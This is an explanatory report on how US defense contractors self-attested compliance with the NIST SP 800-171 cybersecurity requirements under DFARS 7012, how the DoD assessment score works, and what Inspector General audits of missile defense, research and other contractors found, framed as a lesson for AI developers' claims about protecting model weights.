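# Self-attested cybersecurity among US defense contractors: what audits and assessments found, and what it means for AI developers' security claims

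## How defense contractors vouched for their own cybersecurity

Self-attestation is an organization's own statement that it meets a security requirement, with no outside check. From 2017, the US Department of Defense (DoD, also called the Department of War since 2025) relied on self-attestation to protect sensitive unclassified information on its contractors' computers. These companies design and build weapons, parts and software for the armed forces, and many hold engineering drawings, research data or source code that a foreign military would want. DoD gave them until the last day of 2017 to meet 110 security requirements and mostly took their word on whether they had. Auditors, a Pentagon assessment center and government lawyers have since compared some of those claims with the contractors' actual systems. The results matter outside defense too, because AI developers now report for themselves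 how well they protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

### The clause and the standard

The information is officially called controlled unclassified information, or CUI. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a rewrite of the relevant procurement rules, defines CUI as information that the government holds, or that a company creates or holds on the government's behalf, if a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits controls on handling or sharing it. Contract clauses use the term "covered defense information", but DoD's final rule in the Federal Register (2016) brought every category of CUI under that term, so the difference rarely matters.

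A contractor's duty to protect CUI comes from clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), DoD's procurement rules. The clause is commonly called DFARS 7012. Its recent text, the Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires "adequate security", meaning protection in proportion to the probability and consequences of a loss. At a minimum, the contractor had to implement the federal standard NIST SP 800-171 by December 31, 2017. It must also report a cyber incident to DoD within 72 hours of discovering it, keep images of the affected systems for at least 90 days, and include the clause in any subcontract that involves the information. Purchases solely of off-the-shelf commercial products are exempt.

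The National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes NIST SP 800-171, which lists the 110 requirements in 14 groups. Each requirement is about a sentence long. Contractors must, for example, limit system access to authorized users, scan for vulnerabilities, escort visitors, and wipe storage media before disposal. ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* records an instruction from DoD that holds contractors to Revision 2, even if a later edition is in force when DoD invites bids.

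### Compliant, with requirements still unmet

Two of the 110 requirements concern paperwork, and both turned out to be important. One requires the contractor to keep a system security plan, which describes the system's boundaries, its connections and how the company meets each requirement. The other requires a plan of action, which lists unmet requirements with dates for fixing them.

A contractor could document its implementation of the standard with a system security plan and plans of action for any requirements it had not met. DoD acknowledged in the preamble to an interim rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2020), that companies could therefore handle CUI "without having implemented all of the 110 security requirements". The rules also set no enforceable dates for closing the gaps.

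DoD's own assessors read the clause the same way. The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) is the Pentagon unit that checks contractors against the standard. Two of its staff, Mason and Salmon, defined "compliant" as having the requirements implemented or a plan of action in place with an expected completion date. Their definition appears in *Defense Industrial Base Controlled Unclassified Information Protection and Cybersecurity Assessment*, a slide deck with figures from June 2020, on a slide that also includes the words "Not a Pass / Fail". So a contractor that told DoD it complied with DFARS 7012 while dozens of requirements stood unmet was not necessarily making a false statement, and a count of unmet requirements is not enough to show how many promises contractors broke.

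### Two kinds of attestation

Until November 2020, companies attested to their cybersecurity by bidding on a contract. According to the Department of Defense (DoD), they "self-attest that they will implement the requirements" when they submit an offer. This promise of future compliance included no score, and DFARS 7012 gave DoD no means of verifying it before awarding the contract. The only duty to disclose applied to contracts awarded before 1 October 2017, under which the contractor had 30 days from award to tell DoD's chief information officer which requirements it had not implemented. Later contracts carried no such duty, so a firm with forty unmet requirements could send DoD the same statement as a firm with none.

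Some scores existed before November 2020. DIBCAC ran a pilot in 2019 and entered its assessment results in a DoD database, the Supplier Performance Risk System (SPRS). But no rule required contractors to have a score there.

That changed on 30 November 2020, when the interim rule added two clauses. Under the first, DFARS 7019, a company that must implement the standard needs an assessment no more than three years old to be considered for award, according to the clause's later text, the Department of Defense's *Notice of NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2023). A self-assessment is enough. The second, DFARS 7020, required contractors to give DoD access to their facilities, systems and staff when it wanted to look more closely, and to make sure that subcontractors had posted their own results before giving them work.

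Neither clause set a minimum score. The contracting officer had to verify that a current assessment was on record, but under these clauses a bidder with a score of 20 was as eligible as one with 110. Still, an assessor can check whether a posted score is accurate because, unlike a promise to implement security requirements, it describes the system on a given date.

### How the score works

The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020) sets out how the score is calculated. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it does not meet, so a system that misses enough requirements scores below zero. The score is therefore neither a count of requirements met nor a percentage, though people may read it as one because there are also 110 requirements.

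The weights reflect DoD's judgment of how much harm a gap could do. Five points go where a failure could lead to significant exploitation of the network or to the theft of CUI. Limiting access to authorized users is one of these, because the other access controls achieve little without it. Three points go where the damage would be specific and confined, as when a phone with unencrypted CUI puts at risk only what is on the phone. The remaining requirements cost one point each. Counting through the methodology's scoring template gives this distribution:

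| Points lost if unmet | Number of requirements | Most that a contractor can lose |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42 | 210 |
| 5, or 3 with partial credit | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 42 |
| 1 | 51 | 51 |
| No value (system security plan) | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 110 | 313 |

A contractor that met none of the scored requirements would lose 313 points and finish at 110 − 313 = −203, the lowest possible score. The system security plan carries no points because the assessment starts from it. If a contractor has no plan, the assessor gives no score and instead records that the assessment could not be completed and that the contractor does not comply with DFARS 7012.

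Contractors can get partial credit on only two requirements, multifactor authentication and encryption. A company loses five points if nobody uses multifactor authentication, which means logging in with something more than a password, and three if only remote and privileged users have it. It loses five points if it has no encryption, and three if it has encryption but most of it lacks validation under FIPS 140, the federal testing program for cryptographic products.

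The methodology differs from the older reading of "compliant" because under it, plans of action "are not a substitute for a completed requirement". A contractor that has not finished its initial roll-out of a measure loses the points even if it has a plan, and it loses three more if it lacks a plan of action for an unmet requirement. A company could therefore comply with DFARS 7012 in DIBCAC's sense while scoring far below 110.

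The scoring still leaves some room for judgment. A requirement with a "temporary deficiency", such as an encryption module whose validation was voided by a software patch, counts as implemented if a plan of action addresses the deficiency. There is no fixed limit on how long "temporary" may last. A security measure that an old machine tool cannot support can also count as implemented if the system security plan describes the exception and any mitigations. A company that forbids wireless access loses no points for lacking wireless protections, though it should have a policy that keeps wireless switched off.

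### One contractor's score, line by line

A hypothetical machine shop makes aircraft brackets from CUI drawings. It has a system security plan and a plan of action for every gap except one.

| What an assessor would find | Requirement | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | | | 110 |
| Multifactor authentication for remote users and administrators only | 3.5.3 | −3 | 107 |
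| Encryption in use, most of it without FIPS validation | 3.13.11 | −3 | 104 |
| No scans for vulnerabilities | 3.11.2 | −5 | 99 |
| A firewall that lets traffic through unless a rule blocks it | 3.13.6 | −5 | 94 |
| No test of the incident response plan | 3.6.3 | −1 | 93 |
| No screening of staff before they get access to CUI | 3.9.1 | −3 | 90 |
| No plan of action for the missing screening | 3.12.2 | −3 | 87 |
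| No wireless access, and a policy that forbids it | 3.1.16, 3.1.17 | 0 | 87 |
| An old milling machine that cannot run antivirus software, described in the system security plan | 3.14.2 | 0 | 87 |

The correct score is 87. But suppose the owner believes that a plan of action counts as implementation, which is roughly what "compliant" meant under DFARS 7012. The first five gaps all have plans, so the owner doesn't deduct points for them, takes only the last two deductions, and posts 104. That score is 17 points too high, though the owner has not lied about any fact. Another owner might know the rule and post 104 anyway, and the two entries in SPRS would look identical.

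The SPRS database shows one summary score for each system security plan and the date by which the contractor expects to reach 110, but not the result for each requirement. A company with 23 one-point gaps also scores 87, though DoD weights each of those gaps as less serious than an open firewall.

### Basic, Medium and High

The scoring rules are the same no matter who does the assessment, but some assessments are more thorough than others. The Department of Defense methodology assigns a level of confidence to each depth of assessment.

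In a Basic Assessment, a contractor assesses itself by reviewing its own system security plan, then posts the resulting score. The Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Requirements* (2023), the text of DFARS 7020, includes a confidence rating in its definition of a Basic Assessment. It rates confidence in the score as "Low", the lowest of three levels, "because it is a self-generated score".

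In a Medium Assessment, trained DoD staff read the system security plan and look for descriptions that fail to address the relevant requirement. They may also discuss the plan with the contractor. Because they are assessing the document, a well-written plan could get a good result even if the network is badly run.

In a High Assessment, DoD assessors ask for recent scan results, inventories and configuration records, or have the contractor demonstrate a measure such as multifactor authentication. In the weekly schedule Mason and Salmon describe, the team arrives on Monday afternoon, spends three days interviewing, examining and testing, and briefs the company on Friday morning. The contractor then has 14 business days to rebut findings or show that it meets requirements the team did not observe, so the final score may be higher than the team's initial findings suggested. During the COVID-19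 pandemic, DoD allowed virtual High Assessments, in which some requirements are neither demonstrated nor tested.

Every High Assessment begins with the contractor submitting a Basic Assessment, so the same system gets two scores, a posted one and an assessed one. DIBCAC listed the difference between them as one of the things it planned to track.

The government itself assessed few contractors. The Department of Defense's *Supporting Statement*, a filing that justified the paperwork burden of the two clauses, reports that an average of 39,204 companies a year won awards containing DFARS 7012. DoD expected a third of them, 13,068, to complete a Basic Assessment each year. Of these, 8,823 would be small firms. DoD planned Medium Assessments at 148 of the small firms and High Assessments at 81, so about one in forty would receive a government assessment in a given year. In the interim rule, DoD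 put the total number of contractors at about 220,000 and acknowledged that it could not assess them all on site every three years.

The same filing estimated that calculating a Basic score would take thirty minutes. That is plausible only if the company has already examined its systems and just needs to add up the results. Otherwise, it would have to answer 110 items in half an hour, mostly from memory.

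### What became of the clauses, and CMMC

DFARS 7019 and 7020 lasted a little over five years. On 1 February 2026, DoD's contracting officers began working from class deviations, which are orders to use rewritten text in place of the published regulations. According to *Why the RFO Ended DFARS 7019 and 7020*, an article from the compliance vendor Summit 7, contractors no longer had to conduct Basic Assessments and post the scores under those two clauses. The Department of War's July 2026 revision confirms this. Its list of clauses to insert in contracts includes DFARS 7012 and a new clause, 252.240-7997, with the same title as DFARS 7020, but neither 7019 nor 7020. Its policy on these assessments mentions Medium and High but not Basic. *CMMC Phase 2 Pause*, from another vendor, Kiteworks, describes a further revision of 3 September 2026 that kept DFARS 7012 and the government's power to assess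 contractors. These changes are not final, because DoD plans to follow the deviations with ordinary rulemaking and public comment, according to the law firm Wiley's *DFARS Overhaul Class Deviations*.

Self-assessment continued under the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). DoD launched this program in the same 2020 rule that created DFARS 7019 and 7020, with the aim of no longer relying on contractors' word. Accredited private firms, known as third-party assessors, would inspect and certify a company before it could win a contract. After a long redesign, the Department of Defense (2025) published the rule that put CMMC into contracts. The first version had five levels, and the current one has three. Companies assess themselves at Level 1, Level 2 has a self-assessed and a third-party form, and DIBCAC assesses companies at Level 3. A company official must also affirm each year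 that the company still complies. In July 2026 DoD suspended the move to mandatory third-party certification, which leaves a contractor's own assessment, again posted in SPRS, as the usual basis for award.

### Claim, verified compliance and protection

A contractor's claim is what it told DoD, first as a promise in its offer and later as a posted score. Verified compliance is what an auditor or assessor found when checking the system against the 110 requirements. Protection is how hard it would be for an intruder to get the CUI out. Most of the evidence on contractors compares claims with verified compliance, so conclusions about protection need a separate argument.

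Even a High Assessment does not measure protection directly. The assessors do not need access to the contractor's network, and the procedure does not call for anyone to try to break in. Some deductions are also poor measures of a defense's strength. A company that encrypts its files with a federally approved algorithm still loses three points if the product running the algorithm lacks FIPS validation, even though the files may be just as unreadable to an intruder as they would be with a validated product.

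Even a contractor that truly earned a perfect score, by meeting all 110 requirements, could remain vulnerable to advanced persistent threats. These are patient, well-funded attackers, often working for states, who have the strongest interest in military designs. The Department of Defense wrote in the 2020 rule that the requirements "do not sufficiently address" them.

The score covers only the system that the contractor describes in its system security plan. Mason and Salmon's list of the findings that most concerned DIBCAC's staff in 2020 included contracts that lacked DFARS 7012 and contracts that defined CUI so poorly that neither the company nor the assessors could tell what needed protecting. A contractor with such a contract might post an accurate score of 110 for one network while storing drawings that needed protection on another.

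## The Inspector General's 2019 audit of ten contractors

On 8 June 2018, about five months after the deadline for meeting the 110 requirements, the Secretary of Defense asked DoD's Inspector General to find out whether contractors were protecting CUI. The Inspector General is DoD's internal watchdog, and its auditors can visit contractors and inspect their systems. By then, contractors had reported 248 security incidents in a little over three years. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (July 2019) found weaknesses at all nine contractors whose networks the auditors examined. It also found that the DoD offices in charge of the contracts had no process for discovering such weaknesses themselves.

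### How the auditors arrived at ten

The auditors started with 48,663 open contracts held by 12,075 contractors. Nearly all came from a federal procurement database, filtered for contracts worth more than $1 million. The auditors asked each contracting office which of its contracts required contractors to keep CUI on their own networks. They then shuffled the answers in Excel and took the first contractor listed under each DoD component (a military service, command or agency). This sample had 26 contractors according to the main text, but 24 according to an appendix.

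The auditors had to drop 17 of the 26 contractors after contacting them. Some contracts had expired, some involved no CUI, and some companies kept the CUI on government-supplied equipment. The contracting offices had listed these contracts as putting CUI on the company's own network, so DoD's information was wrong or out of date for about two-thirds of the contractors.

That left nine contractors. The auditors added a tenth, Contractor H, to see whether it had fixed weaknesses they had reported in a 2018 audit of missile defense contractors. They called the companies A to J to protect their identities. Contractor C worked on government equipment, so the auditors examined only a security incident there. The findings on security measures therefore concern H's network and those of eight contractors from the sample.

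The auditors tested only some of the 110 requirements, ones they judged especially critical to protecting CUI. The DoD Office of Inspector General explained this choice in *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023), a later review of five of its audits. The auditors interviewed managers and engineers, checked how systems were set up, compared vulnerability scans taken months apart, and inspected the buildings' physical security.

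### Eleven weaknesses, and the rule behind each count

The auditors grouped their findings into eleven weaknesses. They did not measure all of them against NIST SP 800-171, so not every count shows failures to meet that standard.

| Weakness | Contractors, out of nine | Measured against |
|---|---|---|
| Idle sessions or failed logons not locked soon enough | 8 | Partly the standard, partly DoD's rule for its own systems |
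| Multifactor authentication missing for some or all users | 7 (9 at the start) | The standard |
| Passwords too short | 7 | DoD's rule for its own systems |
| Known vulnerabilities not fixed in time | 6 | The contractor's own policy or stated practice |
| CUI unprotected on removable media | 6 | The standard |
| Activity logs not produced or reviewed | 3 | The standard |
| Users given access without regard to their duties | 3 | The standard |
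| No scans for vulnerabilities | 2 | The standard |
| Weak physical security | 2 | The standard |
| No oversight of an outside network provider | 1 | The standard |
| Security incidents not documented and tracked | 1 | The standard |

When the auditors arrived, nine of the ten contractors had gaps in their use of multifactor authentication. Contractors A and D did not use it at all, and B, E, F, G, H, I and J lacked it on some workstations. The audit's summary and its table of weaknesses by contractor count only seven because, according to a footnote, they leave out A and G, which switched it on during the audit. Nine is the better figure for judging self-attestation. All nine companies had contracts containing DFARS 7012, and the deadline had passed.

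The same seven contractors make up the count for passwords, so the two rows are not independent. NIST SP 800-171 sets no minimum password length. The auditors judged contractors against the 15-character minimum that DoD sets for its own systems, while acknowledging that it did not bind contractors. Contractor I, for example, required 12 characters.

The largest count in the table, eight contractors for lockouts, is also the weakest finding. The standard requires sessions to lock after a period of inactivity and requires a limit on failed logons, but it gives no number for either. DoD's internal rule is 15 minutes and three attempts. The auditors said that contractors B, D, E, F and J met the intent of the standard on failed logons because they had weighed the risks, and that F also complied on inactivity. The auditors asked agencies to address lockout settings at only four contractors. Contractor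 A never locked accounts, regardless of the number of failed logons. Contractor H locked accounts after three failures but allowed three more tries every 25 minutes, indefinitely, to reduce work for its help desk. D and G let computers sit idle for an hour before locking them.

The findings on unpatched software are better evidence. Contractors A and D did not scan their networks for vulnerabilities, although A's parent company scanned every night and sent it a list of patches to install. For seven others, the auditors compared two scans taken two to four months apart and found that only Contractor I had followed its own rules. The public version of the audit redacts the totals for every company except Contractor G. A July 2018 scan of G's network found 638 vulnerabilities, and 432 of them remained in September, including 37 rated critical and 333 rated high. One of the high vulnerabilities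 had been public since December 2015. Contractor B had not fixed a vulnerability for which a patch had been available since 2011. Contractor J's policy required it to address high vulnerabilities within 48 hours, but five remained after four months.

These failures are hard to excuse even on the lenient reading of DFARS 7012, which accepted plans of action. The standard calls for such a plan when a company cannot fix a vulnerability promptly. Contractors B, E, F, G and H had no plan for the vulnerabilities the auditors selected. An official at F said there were too many vulnerabilities to track, and one at G said keeping a full list would take too much effort.

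Six contractors let staff copy CUI to removable media without adequate protection. Contractors D, F and G let staff use any device. Contractor E controlled thumb drives and external hard drives but not CDs and DVDs, reasoning that discs hold less. Contractors B, D and H fell short on both activity logs and least privilege, the principle that users get only the access their jobs require. Contractor H had bought a tool for producing activity reports but set it up on only 18 of its more than 200 devices because it lacked the storage for the rest.

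### Contractors D, F and H

Contractor D, apparently a small business, worked for the Army Corps of Engineers and had eight of the eleven weaknesses. Its staff logged on with only a username and password. The system administrator knew the contract contained DFARS 7012, but told the auditors that multifactor authentication was a financial hardship for small businesses and, as far as the administrator knew, not standard among them. The company promised to add it by June 2019. Employees had complained about retyping their passwords, so idle computers stayed unlocked for 60 minutes. The office manager said few visitors came, so the company kept no visitor log, did not monitor the building, and had nothing to keep people away from the servers. Everyone had the same access to the CUI system because some employees did several jobs. The company did not require encryption on removable media because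 the administrator thought the information was not "sensitive enough".

The missing multifactor authentication and scans alone would have taken ten points off Contractor D's score under the scoring method DoD introduced later, but in 2018 nobody had asked it for one. The Corps' representative for the contract did not know about DFARS 7012 and had seen no need to ask for the company's system security plan.

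Contractor F, which worked for U.S. Transportation Command, is a harder case. It required multifactor authentication for people connecting from outside, but not for staff at their desks, because it regarded its guarded buildings as a substitute. The guards did provide some protection, since a thief with a stolen password would still have to get into the building or pass the second check on remote logons. But an attacker who gets malicious software onto a machine inside the building avoids both obstacles, and may then need only a password to pose as another user. This was a practical concern at Contractor F, whose scans showed that in October 2018 it still had a vulnerability, known since December 2017, that could let an attacker remotely weaken its defenses against malicious software.

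F's arrangement would probably have earned partial credit under the later scoring. Transportation Command agreed that F should fix it, and F began a trial at one site to see how multifactor authentication would affect daily work. When the command checked on 17 June 2019, F had taken no further action on authentication or vulnerabilities.

Contractor H knew about its weaknesses from an earlier audit, which found in May 2017 that it relied on passwords alone. Eighteen months later it still had not extended multifactor authentication to every machine, and an official explained that administrators had to configure each of 200 workstations by hand. H had also hired an outside company to guard the edge of its network without a service-level agreement, which would have set out what the provider had to do, so H had no oversight of the provider's work. The earlier audit had found this problem too.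 Contractor I, which was also in that audit, had made more progress. It had acknowledged the authentication gap in a plan of action, and by February 2019 it reported that 95 percent of its workstations had multifactor authentication software.

### Classified material on a commercial cloud

At Contractor C, classified information ended up on unclassified systems, where it should never be. In November 2016, an employee wrote a monthly status report for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works to counter weapons of mass destruction. Employees had concerns about the report but shared it electronically with one another before sending it to the agency, which noticed a problem. By then, classified material had spread to the company's internal network, a commercial cloud service and a webmail server.

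The agency opened an investigation that month and concluded in December that the company had contained the spill, but it did not follow up to make sure. According to the DoD Office of Inspector General, the classified information stayed unprotected on the cloud and the webmail server for almost two years. The agency had left it to Contractor C to tell the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees contractors' cleanup of such incidents, but the company had not. Company officials and the agency disagreed about what the agency had told the company. Contractor C took up the matter again in September 2018 only because the auditors asked about it.

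The auditors recommended a review of the responsible contracting officer's performance. The agency reviewed it and saw no reason for discipline, because no DoD policy required the officer to confirm that classified information was gone from a contractor's network or cloud.

The agency had assumed without checking that a security problem was over, and other DoD offices were treating the CUI requirements in much the same way. None of this shows how many of the 110 requirements contractors met.

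### Why nobody at DoD had noticed

The auditors asked each contracting office how it knew that its contractors complied with NIST SP 800-171, and most offices did not know whether they did. A lawyer for the Navy command that oversaw Contractor B considered the company's self-certification sufficient oversight and doubted that the command had the right to check. An official at the Missile Defense Agency believed that Contractors H and I were fully compliant because each had written a system security plan saying how it would deal with its weaknesses. The auditors replied that a plan to implement a measure is not evidence that the measure exists or works. The Air Force and the Defense Contract Management Agency, which administers many DoD contracts, were waiting for higher-level instructions.

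These offices had some reason to think that checking was not their job. DoD told contractors at an information day in June 2017 that it would not require on-site verification. That September, its procurement policy office wrote that DFARS 7012 did not require the government to monitor how contractors implemented the standard. An official at Contractor E recalled staff of DoD's chief information officer saying that DoD would keep relying on self-certification. In November 2018, while the audit was under way, a senior DoD official issued guidance that encouraged on-site assessments, but offices were not required to follow it.

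Many offices did not know which companies held CUI, so they could not have checked the right ones. DoD tracked which contracts included DFARS 7012, but a Navy official pointed out in reply to the audit that this is little help when the clause goes into every contract. The auditors concluded that DoD did not know how much of its information contractors had, and so could not determine whether they were protecting it.

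### Objections

The auditors called their sample nonstatistical and did not give a failure rate for defense contractors, which the sample cannot provide. They took one contractor per component, which gave a small agency the same weight as the Army. They also took the first name on a shuffled list of contracts, which favored companies with many contracts; the nine sampled contractors held 3,374 between them. Smaller companies, or ones with only small contracts, might have done better or worse.

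Still, the result on multifactor authentication is hard to attribute to chance. If half of all contractors had fully implemented it, a simple random sample of eight would contain eight failures only once in 256 draws. This sample was not a simple random one, so that figure is only a rough guide, but the selection method would have had to be badly skewed to produce eight failures out of eight if most contractors complied. We can't make the same inference about weaknesses that the auditors found at only two or three companies.

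The audit is also limited because the auditors had no scores to compare with their findings. They had only the promise implied in each bid, and they did not report which of the nine had a plan of action for each unmet requirement. Readers therefore cannot tell from the audit how far contractors overrated themselves or how many attested falsely. Several contractors knew about their own gaps. Contractor I had written its gap down, and Contractor D's administrator readily explained why the company used passwords alone. DoD could have learned both facts by asking. The audit is stronger evidence that a contractor's attestation gave DoD very little information than that contractors were lying.

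The Navy objected that the auditors had gone beyond their objective by criticizing contracting offices, which had no policy telling them to verify anything. The auditors conceded that no such requirement existed when they began, but said that DoD and its contractors share responsibility for protecting the information.

The auditors wanted DoD to hold contractors to the department's own rules on passwords and lockouts. DoD's principal deputy chief information officer objected that those rules were meant for national security systems, and that a federal regulation prohibits agencies from adding their own requirements for CUI. The government had created the CUI program to replace a patchwork of agency rules with one standard. The DoD Office of Inspector General argued that the same regulation allows agencies to specify data that needs stricter controls, so DoD could require longer passwords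 wherever a loss would do serious harm.

Even if the auditors were right about the regulation, their reply settles only what DoD could have required from then on. The contractors had promised to meet NIST SP 800-171, which contains neither a 15-character minimum nor a 15-minute limit, so a company with 12-character passwords had not broken that promise by using them. The Defense Contract Management Agency made a similar point and suggested taking the stricter requirements to NIST. The auditors answered that information should not be marked as CUI if disclosing it would do no harm. If so, the standard is too weak for all CUI, which is a reason to change it, as the agency had proposed. It is therefore safest to leave the password count and about half of the lockout count out of any comparison between contractors' claims and their practice. The findings on authentication, vulnerabilities and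 removable media do not depend on this dispute, although Transportation Command contested the removable media finding at Contractor F, citing DoD guidance under which a policy on removable media, with monitoring, was enough.

### Recommendations still open

When the audit came out, 25 of its recommendations were unresolved, 20 were resolved pending proof that the agencies had acted, and four were closed. U.S. Cyber Command had already confirmed that Contractor A's weaknesses were fixed. DoD's procurement policy office agreed that contracting offices should verify compliance and track who holds CUI, and pointed to a pilot program of assessments planned for that summer.

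In its 2023 review, the DoD Office of Inspector General listed seven recommendations from this audit as still open after 1,531 days, including the five that the procurement office had accepted. Those five covered verifying compliance, tracking CUI and acting against contractors that fell short. The other two, on passwords and lockouts, were disputed. By November 2025, of the seven, only the disputed two remained on the list of open recommendations published for the DoD Office of Inspector General.

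## Inspector General reviews of missile defense, research and fraud cases

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Logical and Physical Access Controls at Missile Defense Agency Contractor Locations* (2018) covered seven companies that held technical data on ballistic missile defense systems. The auditors returned to two of them, Contractors H and I, for the 2019 report. In 2022 they reported on ten research contractors, and in 2023 they combined their audits with evidence from fraud investigations. They found weaknesses at all seven missile defense contractors and all ten research contractors, but some of the weaknesses were slight, and the two groups were at different stages of their promises.

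### Seven missile defense contractors, before the deadline

Congress ordered the 2018 audit after the Missile Defense Agency's director warned a House subcommittee that attackers might reach the agency's data through its contractors. From 631 active contracts the auditors picked 12, held by ten contractors. They dropped three contractors whose contracts had ended or involved no missile defense data, and labeled the other seven A to G. (The letters do not match those in the 2019 audit.)

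They chose contracts by value, by company size and by whether the contractor had recently reported a cyber incident. Contractors with reported incidents held 89 of the 631 contracts but 8 of the 12 in the sample. A reported incident could mean weak defenses or staff alert enough to notice an intrusion, so it is hard to say which way this selection biased the results.

Six of the seven contractors had contracts containing DFARS 7012, which required them to implement NIST SP 800-171 by December 31, 2017. The auditors worked from March to December of that year, so contractors with unmet requirements had not yet missed the deadline. The seventh, Contractor E, did not have the clause in its contract. When the agency tried to add it, the company said it would cost the government about $10.53 million, and the agency gave up, although the company said it planned to implement the standard anyway.

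The auditors tested authentication, access, logging, encryption and several other areas. By their count all seven contractors failed to deal properly with known vulnerabilities. For five of them, the auditors compared two scans of the unclassified network taken one to two months apart:

| Contractor | Vulnerabilities in first scan | Still there in second scan | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
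| A | 3,230 | 347 | 11% |
| B | 821 | 9 | 1% |
| C | 16 | 13 | 81% |
| E | 600 | 47 | 8% |
| G | 305 | 267 | 88% |

Contractors B and G both count as failures here, but B had fixed 99 percent of the vulnerabilities on its list. The nine that remained were of medium or low severity, while all 267 of G's were critical or high. Contractor C had few vulnerabilities, but five critical ones were still open after 56 days, although its own limit was 30. Of the other two contractors, D did not run its first scan until May 2017, six years after it began working with missile defense data, and F did not scan the one workstation it used for such data.

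Five contractors lacked multifactor authentication for some or all users, four did not review their activity logs consistently, and five did not restrict removable media, although two of those five, A and G, encrypted what staff copied. The auditors also faulted four contractors for short passwords and five for slow or missing lockouts. The standard sets no numeric limits for these, so the auditors took theirs from industry recommendations and DoD guidance. These two counts, like the corresponding ones in the 2019 audit, should therefore carry less weight.

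The auditors tested access rights by sampling user accounts. At Contractor E, they drew 44 of 575 accounts. If 5 percent of all accounts had been wrongly granted, a sample of 44 would contain no errors only about one time in ten (0.95⁴⁴ ≈ 0.10), so a sample without errors would have given 90 percent confidence that the error rate was below 5 percent. The sample had six problem accounts. Two lacked a request form, two gave people access to the wrong system, and two had no stated justification. Across the contractors, six of the seven systems tested failed.

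The audit also recorded what contractors said they would do next, which allows a limited check on whether they did it. Contractors B, C and D said they would have multifactor authentication by the December 2017 deadline. The auditors confirmed that B did. Contractor D was almost certainly the company labeled H in the 2019 audit, because D was the only one of the seven that had hired an outside firm to guard its network without a service-level agreement. If so, D missed the deadline by at least a year. Under DoD's reading of DFARS 7012 at the time, both B's and D's plans would have counted toward compliance.

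The agency's director rejected much of the criticism. He argued that DFARS 7012 required contractors only to self-attest, and that the agency lacked both the authority and the staff to check more than 500 contractor and subcontractor networks a year. The auditors replied that a DoD memorandum of September 2017 let agencies write oversight into their contracts. The memorandum did not require this, so the agency had broken no rule. But the agency had told each contractor that it reserved the right to inspect, and then had not set up a process for doing so. All six of the auditors' recommendations were unresolved when the audit came out.

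DoD's own missile defense sites had similar problems. Defense Daily's *IG Says DoD Not Properly Protecting Technical Missile Defense Info* describes a companion audit that found missing multifactor authentication, unfixed vulnerabilities and unlocked server racks. The DoD Office of Inspector General examined only classified networks in that audit, so the results are not directly comparable with those for contractors. But they suggest that self-attestation may not explain every gap at a contractor.

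### Ten research contractors, three years after the deadline

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) covered universities and companies that do military research. The auditors worked from January to October 2021, more than three years after the compliance deadline, so contractors could no longer say, as they could in 2017, that they still had time. The auditors picked 15 of 15,187 contracts, again without random sampling, and dropped five because the contractor held no CUI, the contract ended or an earlier audit had recently covered the company. Because of the pandemic, they inspected the remaining ten contractors by screen-sharing and screenshots. As before, they tested only the requirements they considered critical.

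| Weakness | Contractors, out of ten |
|---|---|
| CUI on removable media not protected by automated controls | 5 |
| Multifactor authentication or strong passwords not enforced | 4 |
| Inactive user accounts left open | 4 |
| Vulnerabilities not fixed in time, or no plan for fixing them | 3 |
| CUI on workstations not encrypted | 2 |
| Physical access not adequately monitored | 2 |
| No monitoring of network traffic or full virus scans | 1 |
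| No incident response plan | 1 |

All ten contractors appear in the table, but four appear only once. For Contractors E and G, the single finding was about removable media, which was also the most disputed issue. Both had policies on which devices staff could use, but the auditors wanted software to enforce them. The Navy's Sea Systems Command pointed out that, under the standard, organizations "can" use technical or nontechnical controls, and that "can" does not mean "must". The auditors answered that a policy alone will not stop someone who intends to steal data. That is true, but the contractors had promised to meet the standard, and the auditors' answer is about good security rather than what the standard requires. A fair reading of this audit would set aside the removable media count and rely on the findings about authentication and vulnerabilities.

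Contractor F used multifactor authentication for its cloud system but let people log back in with a single factor for 72 hours afterwards. Its administrator called this an oversight and corrected it. The contractor had also switched off its firewall's logs and alerts because few people worked on the project and the administrator trusted them. Full virus scans conflicted with a cost-saving rule that computers be shut down outside working hours, and the last quick scan was 30 days old. Contractor C blamed the pandemic for its delay in adopting multifactor authentication and said supply shortages were why its workstations were unencrypted. Contractor I had not fixed a vulnerability that the software's maker had fixed in 2017.

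All ten contractors had assessed themselves against the standard, so the auditors could compare the contractors' scores with their own findings. The auditors in 2019 had no such scores. DoD blacked out the numbers in the public version, but the remaining text shows that the auditors considered some of the scores low, apparently those of Contractors A, C and D. Five others (E, F, G, I and J) scored above an undisclosed figure, even though the auditors found problems at each. The auditors concluded that relying on self-assessment "is not an effective method for determining compliance".

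The auditors' published evidence does not fully support that conclusion. A contractor that has unmet requirements and posts a low score is reporting honestly, and DoD could have learned something from that score. A contractor can also have one or two gaps and still earn a high score. The auditors tested selected requirements and did not calculate a score for any contractor, so the audit does not show whether the five higher scores were inflated, or by how much. The evidence is stronger against DoD, which had not verified the security of eight of the ten contractors. Four of the ten contracting officers had never asked for a system security plan.

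### A scoring rule for new contracts only

The 2020 rule requiring posted scores applied to contracts and orders awarded after November 30, 2020, and to older contracts only if DoD modified them to extend the work. It covered none of the ten contracts in the audit. The auditors first recommended a policy of verifying compliance on older contracts too. DoD's head of contracting policy refused, saying this would require new rulemaking and costly renegotiation, and that all ten contractors had posted scores anyway.

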